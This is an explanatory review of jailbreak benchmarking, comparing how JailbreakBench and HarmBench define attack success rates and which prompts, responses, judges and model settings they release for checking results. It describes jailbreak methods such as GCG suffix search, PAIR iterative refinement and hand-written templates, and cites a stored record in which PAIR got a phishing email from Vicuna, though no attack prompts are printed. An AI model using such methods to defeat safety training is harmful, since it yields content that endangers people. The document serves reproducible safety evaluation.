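# Artifact requirements in jailbreak benchmarks: prompts, defenses, judges and target models in JailbreakBench and HarmBench

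## What a jailbreak success rate measures, and why early rates could not be compared

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a phishing email that steals passwords. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce harmful content it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are role-plays that people write by hand, and others are near-gibberish strings that a program finds by search. Papers that introduce a new jailbreak method usually report how well it works as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR).

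Early jailbreak success rates were hard to check and harder to compare between papers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix this, each with a benchmark of the same name. Each benchmark offers a fixed list of harmful requests, a fixed way of scoring attacks, and a set of artifacts. An artifact is anything a team releases so that others can check a result, such as prompts, responses, labels, code, settings or model weights.

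### From a harmful request to a percentage

The measurement starts with a list of behaviors, each a single harmful task such as writing a phishing email. An attack turns each behavior into an attack prompt, the exact text sent to the model, which HarmBench calls a "test case". The target model, a specific version of a model, returns a response. A judge then labels the response a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge can be a human reader, a simple rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses labeled successes.

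Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task in one line:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^{*} \ \text{ subject to } \ \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}$$

$G$ is the goal, the harmful request that states the behavior. $P$ is the attack prompt, and $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the target model's response to it. $\text{JUDGE}$ takes the response and the goal and returns true or false. $\mathcal{T}^{*}$ is the set of all sequences, of any length, of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so $P$ can be any text. The formula defines harm only through $\text{JUDGE}$, so a team that changes its judge changes the task as well as the scoring.

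HarmBench supplies the rate. For one behavior $y$, one attack method $g$ and one target model $f$:

$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y)$$

The method $g$ generates $N$ attack prompts for the behavior, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The model's response to prompt $x_i$ is $f_T(x_i)$, which is $T$ tokens long. HarmBench generates this response by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same input should give the same output. The judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

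Suppose a benchmark has ten behaviors and an attack writes one prompt for each. If the judge marks four of the ten responses 1, for success, the average over the behaviors is 40%. Now suppose the attack writes five prompts per behavior, and the judge marks ten of the 50 responses as successes, spread over six behaviors. Averaging HarmBench's formula over the behaviors gives 10 out of 50, or 20%. A team that counts a behavior as broken if any of its prompts works would report 6 out of 10, or 60%, from the same responses.

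Both figures are called ASR, and readers often cannot tell which one a paper reports. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) reviewed the literature and found that definitions are frequently ambiguous and that the code accompanying a paper often omits the calculation.

A success rate never depends on the attack alone. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and scored the results with three judges. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language ranked first of the eight, at 96.0%, when the judge was a keyword rule, and last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model following a written rubric.

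### What the attacker can reach

Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters, while a black-box attack uses only the model's responses to prompts. A transfer attack is built against one model or undefended system and reused unchanged on another.

Four attacks recur in the literature on both benchmarks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a white-box method that uses the model's gradients to search for a string to append to the request. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a black-box method in which a second language model drafts and revises the prompts. Prompt with random search combines a hand-written template with a trial-and-error search that needs no gradients. The fourth attack uses only a hand-written template, which people share online and users can fill in with any behavior.

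### Nine ways of scoring in ten papers

Before building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten earlier papers on automated attacks, most of them from 2023, and counted at least nine different evaluation setups.

| Setup | Behaviors | Judge | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One broad behavior (offensive text), plus three tasks of another kind | Offensive-text classifier and rules | 1 |
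| B | AdvBench | Matching of refusal phrases | 2 |
| C | 43 broad categories of harm | GPT-4, shown the behavior | 1 |
| D | 40 | Human readers | 1 |
| E | 50, taken from AdvBench | GPT-4, shown the behavior and the prompt | 2 |
| F | 42 | GPT-4, shown the prompt but not the behavior | 1 |
| G | AdvBench | An OpenAI GPT model, shown the prompt but not the behavior | 1 |
| H | 100 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier | 1 |
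| I | 390 | ChatGLM, a language model, shown the behavior | 1 |

AdvBench, which appears three times in the table, is a list of 500 harmful instructions that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced together with GCG. When Mazeika and colleagues merged the instructions that asked for the same thing in different words, only 58 distinct behaviors remained. An attack that works on a frequently repeated request is therefore counted as succeeding many times.

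The papers share few comparisons that could be used to rank the methods. The ten papers tested 18 methods, 15 of which appear in only one paper each. GCG, the closest to a common baseline, appears in six papers, but those papers used five different setups. Four papers have no method in common with any other.

Two teams using the same behaviors and the same judge could still get different rates, because there was no standard response length ($T$ in the formula). Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of $T$ alone can change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge is refusal-phrase matching.

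Reported success rates for the GCG attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, vary widely. Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they built a separate prompt for each behavior, and 84% on new behaviors with a single string built to work on many at once. HarmBench reported 31.8%, and JailbreakBench reported 3%.

Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG figures mainly to harder behaviors and a more conservative judge. Their breakdown by source makes the first explanation look weak, at least for this model, because GCG succeeded on only one (6%) of the 18 behaviors that JailbreakBench took from AdvBench. Eighteen behaviors are too few to be conclusive, but the judge and the target model's settings are more likely explanations.

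Two papers can also rank the same attacks in opposite orders. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, and its revised version compares PAIR with GCG on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, with the open-weight model Vicuna-13B-v1.5 as the target. It reports success rates of 88% for PAIR and 56% for GCG. The JailbreakBench paper, using the same behaviors and target, reports 69% for PAIR and 80% for GCG. The attack settings that both papers report are the same, but the judges differ. The PAIR paper used Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, while the JailbreakBench paper used Llama-3-70B, a much larger general model with a prompt written for judging.

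Counting rules could also vary within a single paper. In one table of transfer results, Zou and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 47.4% of behaviors against GPT-3.5 with its best single string, and on 86.6% when success with any of several strings counted. They sampled eight responses per prompt from Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success in any of them, but set the GPT and Claude models to give one repeatable answer. The paper discloses these differences, but the table puts the columns side by side. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a more extreme case from 2023, in which a team compared one response per behavior for GCG with the best of 392 for its own method.

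### Results that nobody else could rerun

Different rules would have mattered less if outsiders could have rescored one team's prompts under another team's rules, but mostly they could not. Chao and colleagues complain that many papers withheld their attack prompts, relied on closed code, or tested proprietary models that the vendor keeps changing. Researchers often withheld prompts because they worried about misuse. Public collections filled the gap only temporarily, and Jailbreak Chat, a website where users had shared hand-written templates, had gone offline.

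They also object to how papers count the effort an attack takes. This matters because an attack that succeeds after ten tries is a different threat from one that needs a quarter of a million. The PAIR paper reports that its own method averages 10 queries per success on Vicuna, compared with about 256,000 per behavior for GCG (500 rounds of search with 512 candidates in each). The difference is real, but the two kinds of query are not equivalent. A GCG query is a calculation on a copy of the model that the attacker already holds, whereas each PAIR query also needs a second language model to write the prompt. Hand-written templates have no count because nobody recorded the hours people spent on them.

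JailbreakBench did not fully avoid this difficulty. It lists the "prompt with random search" attack at an average of two queries on Vicuna, and notes that this figure excludes the queries used to prepare the template and the starting string.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers had already faced a similar problem. To address it, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for classifiers meant to withstand small, malicious changes to a picture. Five of the paper's eight authors later worked on JailbreakBench, whose website reuses RobustBench's code.

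RobustBench could begin from an exact definition of success. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ a classifier that gives every possible label $c$ a score. A change $\delta$ to the image is a successful attack if

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta$$

An attack succeeds when the change belongs to the permitted set $\Delta$ and makes a wrong label score highest. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, one of the leaderboards limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of its range, which is small enough that the true label should stay the same. Checking a success requires no judgment, only comparing two labels and measuring the size of the change.

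The maintainers test every model on the leaderboard with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another and need no tuning. They do this independently of the people who submit the model. They also exclude models with certain features, such as random behavior, because these features tend to defeat the standard attacks without making the classifier much safer. By the time of the paper, the leaderboard included more than 120 evaluations, and anyone could download more than 80 of the models.

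Jailbreaks lack both parts of the definition: a correct label and a limit $\Delta$ on the size of the change. Chao and colleagues identify the lack of a standardized definition of a valid jailbreak as the main obstacle. An image comes with a correct label, but no such label exists for whether a response is harmful, so a fallible judge has to decide. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, explains that limiting the change makes sense when the right answer depends on the input. If a picture of a cat is changed into a picture of a dog, "dog" becomes the correct label. A harmful response is unwelcome whatever the input was, so an attacker may use any input. As a result, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it may satisfy the formal task without exposing a new weakness.

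RobustBench also gained from outsiders who kept trying to break published defenses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to image defenses broke more than 50 of them. It predicts less of this testing for language models, where each attempt takes far more time and computing power. AI agents can now rebuild an attack from its paper, so there may be more testing than predicted. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this, but still lists changing datasets, test code and judging rules as reasons why rates are hard to compare across papers.

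### What it takes to check one rate

With no agreed definition to appeal to, a published rate is only as good as the material that lets someone else recompute it. If the responses are available, an outsider can score them again with another judge and never touch the target model. If only the prompts are, the outsider needs the same model under the same settings. To check a single rate from end to end, an outsider needs:

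- the behaviors, word for word, with the attack prompts, the responses and the judge's label for each response;
- the exact version of the target model, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text), and its decoding settings, including the length of the response;
- the judge itself, with its prompt and its threshold for success;
- the attempt budget, which is the number of responses the attack may draw before a behavior counts as a failure, and the rule that turns labels into a percentage;
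- the code and settings of any defense that stood between the attack and the model;
- the code and settings of the attack, for anyone who wants to run it afresh.

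## What JailbreakBench and HarmBench ask researchers to hand over

JailbreakBench and HarmBench both cover most of that list. JailbreakBench centers on an archive where researchers submit the prompts their attack found, along with the responses and labels, and the results go on a public leaderboard. HarmBench centers on a program with working versions of 18 attacks, which anyone can run on the same behaviors under the same settings.

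### Submitting an attack to JailbreakBench

A team starts with the output of its attack, at most one prompt for each of the benchmark's 100 harmful behaviors. Where the attack found nothing, the team leaves the entry empty. Chao and colleagues reduced the rest to a few lines of code and a form:

1. The team runs its prompts through the library's evaluation function, which sends each one to the target model, has the judge label the response, and saves the results to a log.
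2. The team calls a second function to create the submission. It has to supply the name of the method, the threat model (black-box, white-box or transfer) and the attack's hyperparameters, meaning the settings it ran with. The function writes all of this to a folder.
3. The team zips the folder and attaches it to a public ticket in the project's GitHub repository, along with the title and authors of its paper.

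JailbreakBench requires researchers to submit their prompts and the attack's name, threat model and hyperparameters, but lets them decide which hyperparameters are relevant. The paper's example for PAIR lists the model that writes the prompts, the number of parallel searches (30), the number of rounds (3) and the length limits. Those settings are enough to set up a similar run but not to repeat it exactly, because the model that writes the prompts samples its text at random.

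The first version of the JailbreakBench paper required prompts for two open-weight models, Vicuna-13B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the final version only suggests target models. Teams may not use the benchmark's official judge to guide their search for jailbreak prompts. They do not have to submit the attack's code.

Submitters to JailbreakBench run the evaluation themselves, whereas RobustBench's maintainers test every model. JailbreakBench's maintainers may check submissions by hand, but the main safeguard is that anyone else can check them.

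### What a stored record contains

Each successful prompt becomes one record in the archive. The paper prints an example in which PAIR got a phishing email out of Vicuna:

| Field | In the example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Index, goal, behavior name, category | Number 75, a request for a phishing email, filed under privacy | Whether the team attacked the benchmark's own request |
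| Prompt | The full text | Whether it works when sent again, and whether it still asks for the same thing as the goal |
| Response | The model's full reply | Whether the label is right |
| Queries made, and queries until success | 30 and 5 | How much effort the attack took |
| Tokens in prompts and in responses | 3,564 and 3,729 | What the search cost, and whether the query count is plausible |
| Label | Success | The success rate, by counting |

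Readers can also use the numbers to check one field against another. In the example, 3,729 response tokens over 30 queries come to about 124 per response, which is consistent with the 150-token limit in the example settings.

A summary accompanies each set of records. For PAIR on Vicuna, the first version of the paper shows 82 successes, 4,920 queries and about 1.22 million tokens. Dividing the queries by the successes gives 60.0 per jailbreak, the same figure as in the paper's results. (The 69% that the final version reports for this pair comes from a different judge.)

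The reported query counts can leave out queries that a team made while developing its attack. The library records every query sent through it, but by default it keeps development queries in a separate folder. The submission function reads only the queries that the team marked as part of the final test. A team could therefore try out its attack for weeks beforehand and still report a low count without breaking any rule in the procedure.

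The records contain less information about failed attacks. In the PAIR example, the summary counts 82 submitted prompts, all of them successes, so there is no text to read for the other 18 behaviors. Rescoring these records with a stricter judge can lower the success rate, but a more lenient judge cannot raise it above 82%, because the failed prompts are missing. The query total does seem to include the failures. On Llama-2, PAIR succeeded on four behaviors at 2,205 queries per success, or 8,820 in all. At PAIR's maximum of 90 queries per behavior, those four would account for only 360.

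### The two lists of behaviors

JailbreakBench's list, JBB-Behaviors, has 100 harmful behaviors, ten in each of ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 themselves, sometimes using language models for ideas. They took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), a 2023 competition whose behaviors later became part of HarmBench.

JailbreakBench leaves out duplicates and requests that a text model cannot fulfill, such as AdvBench's request for a music video. Each entry in its dataset has a short name, the goal, a category, a source and a "target". The target is an opening line in which the model agrees to help, and attacks such as GCG search for a prompt that makes this line likely.

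The categories vary in how clearly harmful they are. Malware is an obvious case, but the list also covers tailored legal, economic or medical advice and recommendations for government decisions, which earlier lists covered less. A judge and a reader are more likely to disagree about the advice and government cases, which make up a fifth of the score.

JBB-Behaviors also has 100 benign behaviors that match the harmful ones in topic. They test whether a defense also refuses harmless requests. Without them, a defense that refuses everything would score perfectly, because every attack against it would fail.

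HarmBench's list is five times as long, at 510 behaviors, and more varied. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 combine the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which they used as a guide while writing behaviors by hand. They removed or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons. The result has four parts:

- 200 standard behaviors, which are plain requests like those in AdvBench;
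- 100 copyright behaviors, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics;
- 100 contextual behaviors, where the request refers to an accompanying passage, such as a profile of the person to deceive;
- 110 multimodal behaviors, where the request refers to an image.

HarmBench's contextual behaviors are meant to capture harm that a search engine could not cause. To test this, one member of the team drew 20 behaviors at random from each of three lists and spent ten minutes searching Google for each behavior. The searcher found what was needed for 50% of the sample from AdvBench, 55% of the sample from MaliciousInstruct, another earlier list, and none of HarmBench's contextual sample. The evidence is thin because there was only one searcher, who had helped build the benchmark. But the gap is large, and it makes sense that a web search would not return an email tailored to one invented person.

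Success rates also differ between the parts. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviors and less often on copyright ones, where a response counts as a success only if it contains the protected text. Researchers who report a success rate "on HarmBench" therefore need to say which parts they used.

HarmBench uses 100 behaviors for validation and 410 for the final test. It forbids tuning an attack or defense on the test behaviors or on others with the same meaning. Otherwise a team could fit its method to those particular requests, and the results would overstate how well it works on new ones. JailbreakBench has no such split and scores methods on all 100 of its harmful behaviors.

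A team that develops an attack on JBB-Behaviors and then reports a HarmBench rate may already have tuned on test behaviors, since 27 of the 100 behaviors in JBB-Behaviors come from the TDC/HarmBench source. This could easily happen by accident. Outsiders have to trust that the team complied, because they can't tell from a finished set of prompts what it tuned on.

### HarmBench's pipeline and released results

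HarmBench splits its evaluation into three steps: writing the attack prompts, generating the target model's responses, and labeling those responses. Each step needs only the output of the one before it, so researchers with stored prompts can start at the second step, and those with stored responses can start at the third.

For their own study, Mazeika and colleagues used the pipeline to compare the 18 attacks, from 12 papers, on 33 models, 24 of them open-weight. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

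HarmBench's code and precomputed attack prompts came out on February 26, 2024, shortly after the paper. The prompts are in *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), a 10.4-gigabyte file on the research archive Zenodo. The Zenodo page also has a checksum for confirming that a download is intact and a link to a notebook that prints tables of success rates from the data.

The file is missing a small fraction of the prompts, which were unfinished at release because of problems with certain models. To save space, the team also left out the logs for text behaviors, so the file has the final prompts but not the intermediate ones or the scores that guided the search. The team offered to supply the logs on request.

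HarmBench deliberately withheld some material. For the copyright behaviors, it released only cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that can reveal a match with the protected text but can't be used to recover it. It also removed details that might have helped someone do harm from the contextual passages.

In the first version of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues wrongly wrote that HarmBench's team "do not provide jailbreak artifacts". A footnote in the final version corrects the claim and notes that the code and prompts appeared after HarmBench's paper. The upload was at least three weeks old when the mistake was published, since the first version describes tests from March 18, 2024. Anyone who relies on that version, or on a paper that cites it, may still believe that HarmBench has no prompts to check.

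### Standard attacks or any attack

Both benchmarks publish prompts, but they differ mainly in what they standardize. HarmBench standardizes the attacks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that reusing someone else's code as is does not ensure a fair comparison, because details such as response length can change the result. Running every method inside one program keeps those details the same.

JailbreakBench standardizes only the steps after the attack prompts have been generated. Chao and colleagues accept any attack and archive what it produced, but they don't maintain their own implementations. They chose this approach mainly to accommodate adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense they face. Chao and colleagues call such attacks the gold standard for testing robustness. A fixed collection cannot include them in advance, since each new defense may need an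 attack that nobody has written yet.

Teams on JailbreakBench's leaderboard choose their own settings and how much effort to put in, so a higher success rate may reflect more effort rather than a better method. Comparing query counts corrects for this only in part. Effort is easier to compare in HarmBench, but the results apply to HarmBench's version of each attack. If a method's developers would have tuned it differently, its success rate in HarmBench may be too low.

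HarmBench's approach is better for ranking existing methods. It is less suited to testing whether a new defense holds, because the most important attack is likely to be one that its library doesn't contain.

### Three levels of verification

These choices determine how much an outsider can verify. The easiest check is to rescore the stored responses, which can show that a team miscounted or that its judge was too lenient, but not that the responses came from the stated model under the stated settings.

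Both benchmarks have released enough material for readers to compare judges without running the target models themselves. For example, Stanford's AIMS lab keeps an online catalogue of benchmark results that includes data from runs by Mazeika and colleagues. The data cover about 29 models, 140 behaviors and 16 attacks, or roughly 65,000 combinations. Each response has one verdict from HarmBench's classifier and another from AdvBench's refusal-phrase rule.

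The same catalogue shows why labels have to come with the text of the responses, since readers couldn't otherwise notice when the labels seem inconsistent. In a sample of responses to a request for a bullying message, the page marks one refusal "correct", another refusal "incorrect", and a reply that carried out the request "correct". No single meaning of "correct" fits all three. Perhaps each label covers several attacks, while the page displays the text from only one.

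Resending the stored prompts is a stronger test because it shows whether the model responds as the team reported. For an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can do this as long as the files exist. For a proprietary model, a different result may only mean that the vendor has updated it. Both benchmarks support this check too, except for HarmBench's unfinished prompts and JailbreakBench's empty entries.

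Resending the submitted prompts does not reveal how a team chose them. Suppose a team runs a partly random attack ten times, gets success rates between 40% and 60%, and submits the prompts from the best run. An outsider who resends those prompts will confirm the 60% rate, but someone who runs the attack for the first time should expect a rate closer to 50%.

Only regenerating the prompts from code can expose this. HarmBench supplies the code for its 18 attacks, but for an attack in JailbreakBench's archive, an outsider depends on whatever code the attack's team published elsewhere. Chao and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation in the checklist at the end of the JailbreakBench paper. They say they reported no error bars because they worked from a fixed set of prompts, and measuring the randomness of the attacks was beyond the paper's scope.

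Regenerating the prompts also takes by far the most compute of any check. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG needs about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU, to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, producing one prompt per behavior would take about 33 hours for JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors and more than five days for HarmBench's 400 text behaviors. Measuring how much the attack success rate varies would require several such runs for each model, so most readers who want to check a GCG result will resend the original prompts instead.

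Stored prompts are also easy to misuse. Someone might test a new model or defense on the whole archive, see few successes and conclude that it is safe. The documentation for JBB-Behaviors lists this as an unsuitable use, because old prompts cannot show how the system would fare against an attack designed for it. The archive is good evidence mainly about the systems the attacks originally targeted.

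### How much researchers use the archives

The archive that Chao and colleagues started for JailbreakBench seems to have grown slowly. It opened with prompts from three attacks (GCG, PAIR and a hand-written template), and the final version of the paper, from October 2024, covers four. In October 2026, the AIMS catalogue listed outputs from five attack methods in the archive, with 2,001 items and ten target systems. One addition in two years is very little when researchers often publish new attacks, though the catalogue may not include every submission and the leaderboard could have more.

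According to *Jailbreak artifacts for JailbreakBench*, an entry in the open software index Ecosyste.ms, the team created the artifacts repository on February 20, 2024 and last changed it on November 6, 2024. But the index took that snapshot about an hour after the November change, so there may well have been later changes.

Researchers use JailbreakBench's list of behaviors. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, showed about 30,200 downloads in May 2026. The data was last updated on September 26, 2024, which fits the maintainers' stated plan to fix errors but make no major updates. Frequent changes to the list would make old and new rates harder to compare.

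People also use HarmBench's behaviors without the rest of the benchmark. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, sends 400 of them to 81 models as plain requests, with no attack, and scores the responses with its own classifier. This measures how often a model refuses direct harmful requests. A model can do well on that and still be easy to jailbreak, so a HarmBench score from HELM is not comparable with an attack success rate from HarmBench's own pipeline.

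HarmBench's judges are also used, though unevenly. *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, a collection on Hugging Face, lists about 13,500 downloads for the main classifier and 1,050 for the smaller one meant for validation. Many teams may not need the smaller model because they only score finished attacks. Others may be tuning attacks against the same classifier that later grades them, and the download counts can't distinguish between these two groups.

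## Fixing the target model and its settings

Resending a stored prompt fairly tests a published rate only if the same model receives it and runs in the same way. The model's name alone doesn't ensure this, so a team should record at least the following settings when it generates the responses.

| Setting | What to record | JailbreakBench's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and, for downloaded weights, their numerical precision | Vicuna-13B-v1.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-Preview |
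| System prompt | The full text, or a note that there was none | A prompt about safety for Llama-2, a neutral one for Vicuna |
| Chat template | The markers and spacing around each turn | Supplied by the benchmark's software |
| Decoding method | Greedy or random, with the temperature | Temperature 0 |
| Response length | The maximum number of tokens | 150 by default |
| Host | Who ran the model, and any filters on its input or output | The team's own machines or a hosting company; the submission states which |
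| Date | When the model produced the responses | The submission includes it automatically |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and a temperature of 0 gives greedy decoding. The numbers in the GPT names are version dates: November 6, 2023 and January 25, 2024. HarmBench generates up to 512 tokens per response, and its study covers 33 models, compared with four in JailbreakBench.

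### Versions, system prompts and templates

Mazeika and colleagues tested the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hand-written templates succeeded 24.5% of the time on the June version and 2.8% on the November one. PAIR's success rate also fell, from 46.8% to 35.0%, but the rate for plain requests with no attack rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. OpenAI may have trained the November version to spot well-known templates without making it more cautious overall. A paper that reports a rate on "GPT-3.5" could mean either version, and for hand-written templates the two rates differ almost ninefold.

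The system prompt is also part of the target. JailbreakBench's prompt for Llama-2 includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while its prompt for Vicuna only describes a helpful and polite assistant. This difference may explain part of the gap in attack success between the two models. Llama-2 is probably less cautious without the prompt, which may be one reason GCG's success rates on it vary so much between papers.

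The chat template is easy to overlook. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If a team leaves out a marker or uses another model's format, the input differs from the conversations in which the model learned to refuse. GCG is especially sensitive to formatting because it tunes its string token by token for one exact input. Even an extra space can change how the text splits into tokens, so a stored GCG prompt may fail only because another team's software formats it differently.

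### Why a shorter response can raise the success rate

The finding that response length alone can change the ASR by up to 30% comes from tests with the refusal-phrase rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal as a success. Suppose a model opens with an agreeable sentence and an outline, then refuses to continue at token 200. With a 150-token limit, the response is cut off before the refusal and the rule counts a success, but with a 512-token limit, the rule finds the refusal and counts a failure.

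If the rule searches the whole response, the effect can only go in one direction. Under greedy decoding, the 150-token response is simply the beginning of the 512-token one, so any refusal phrase in the short response is also in the long one. For the same prompts and model, then,

$$\text{ASR}_{150} \geq \text{ASR}_{512}$$

where the subscript is the limit in tokens. A team that cuts responses short will tend to report higher rates, whether or not it means to. Mazeika and colleagues chose 512 tokens to give the rate room to settle.

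With a language model as the judge, it is less clear whether the 150-token limit makes JailbreakBench's rates too low or too high. That limit, a little over 100 words, leaves room for a short phishing email but not for a long program. HarmBench's criteria exclude vague or very short attempts and require actual code when a behavior involves writing it. A response might fail at 150 tokens and pass at 512 because the model had not yet reached the harmful part. But the short limit can also cut off a late refusal. The net effect on the rates depends on which case is more common.

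Teams can avoid most of this problem by storing long responses. Anyone can cut a 512-token response to 150 tokens and score it again, but extending a 150-token response means running the model again.

### Small differences between machines

Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical text on every machine. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then changes the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

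Chao and colleagues consider this effect negligible when a team runs the model itself. They saw larger differences when they ran Vicuna and Llama Guard through Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, but the success rate changed by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Llama Guard was the benchmark's judge at the time, so some of the difference may have come from the scoring rather than the target. JailbreakBench accepts both local and hosted runs, though its maintainers prefer local ones.

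On 100 behaviors, a difference of 1 to 3 percentage points is one to three behaviors. If an outsider reruns a hosted test and gets 67% instead of 69%, that is not a failed replication. A two-point lead on a hosted model is likewise weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

### The same attack on four targets

The choice of target model can affect results far more than the machine it runs on. JailbreakBench's results changed between the first and final versions of its paper, which used different judges, so the table gives the judge for each row.

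| Attack | Judge | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Llama Guard (first version) | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Llama-3-70B (final version) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Hand-written template | Llama Guard (first version) | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with random search | Llama-3-70B (final version) | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

PAIR works on most behaviors against GPT-3.5 but doesn't work at all against Llama-2, so testing it on only one of these models wouldn't show how well it works on the other. The success rate of Prompt with random search varies much less across target models, from 78% to 93%.

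Vicuna is a poor target for telling attacks apart because almost every attack succeeds on it. In the final version, the success rates of PAIR and prompt with random search differ by 20 points on Vicuna and by 90 points on Llama-2. The hand-written template does well on Vicuna but fails completely on the other three models. Results on Vicuna alone therefore give little reason to think an attack would work on other models.

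Chao and colleagues attribute Llama 2's resistance to Meta's training, which included jailbreak prompts. HarmBench's results support this explanation. Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat are both fine-tuned from Llama 2, so they differ mainly in later training. In the 13-billion-parameter versions, GCG succeeded on 67.0% of attempts against Vicuna and 30.0% against Llama 2 Chat. Hand-written templates succeeded on 40.0% and 1.7%, respectively.

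A model's size seems to affect its robustness much less than its family does. Mazeika and colleagues tested six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within families, except on the copyright behaviors. Robustness differed widely between families. This suggests that an attack success rate on Llama-2-7B is a reasonable guide to the larger Llama-2 models but a poor one to another developer's model.

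### GCG on GPT-3.5: what changed after March 2024

Proprietary models add another problem because the vendor can change the system without changing its name. JailbreakBench provides an example, though its paper's account is hard to follow.

Chao and colleagues tested GCG on the GPT models as a transfer attack, using prompts built on an open-weight model. In the first version of their paper, the attack succeeded on 34% of behaviors against GPT-3.5 and 1% against GPT-4. In a note under the table, they date the tests to March 18, 2024, and report that the rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% after they released their prompts. In the final version, the remark about this drop is in an appendix, while the main table lists 47% for GPT-3.5.

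The 47% figure probably comes from the team scoring its old responses again with the new judge, rather than from a later measurement showing that the attack had recovered. Between the two versions, GCG's rate on Vicuna, whose weights had not changed, rose from 58% to 80%. That is a relative increase of 38%, the same as the increase from 34% to 47% on GPT-3.5. The match could be a coincidence, especially since PAIR's rates fell between versions, but a new judge alone could hardly have raised a 5% rate to 47%.

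The only evidence for the fall is a brief remark, with no date for the second test and no separate figures for the two models. The remark must refer mainly to GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 was already at 1%. Still, a drop from 34% to about 5% is much larger than the differences between machines.

Its cause is uncertain. Chao and colleagues suspect safety patches, and they had shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publishing. OpenAI could have changed the model or added a filter in front of it. It could also have blocked those particular prompts, in which case new GCG prompts might have worked as well as before. An outsider who sees only the responses cannot tell which of these happened.

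Filters cause the same difficulty in HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues could not turn off the filters on Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini Pro, so the attack success rates for these models measure the model and filter together. The rates help readers judge how safe the product was, but they are weak evidence of how well the developer trained the model to refuse.

Readers should therefore treat a rate on a hosted model as a measurement from one date. A team whose tests take several weeks can check for changes by sending the same small set of stored prompts at the start and the end. If those results shift by much more than a few points, the team shouldn't compare the early measurements with the late ones.

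### Neither GPT target is likely to be available

Nobody can settle the question about GCG by rerunning the old test through OpenAI's standard service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down GPT-4-0125-Preview on March 26, 2026, and scheduled GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 for shutdown on September 28, 2026. By November 18, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having happened as planned.

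The schedule alone is not conclusive. In April 2025, a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum asked why an older GPT-3.5 version still worked seven months after its shutdown date. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread, a developer pointed out that OpenAI had announced an October shutdown date for a GPT-4 version it had already retired in March. Still, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 is very probably gone. Anyone who needs to be certain can send it a single request.

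The retirement date can also depend on the host. Microsoft's *model retirements* page listed November 11, 2025 for the same GPT-3.5 version on Azure, its cloud service, more than ten months before OpenAI's own date.

HarmBench also depends on model versions that OpenAI can shut down. It left out the versions from March 2023 because OpenAI had not guaranteed them beyond June 2024, but the shutdown dates for the four OpenAI versions used in its text tests have now passed too.

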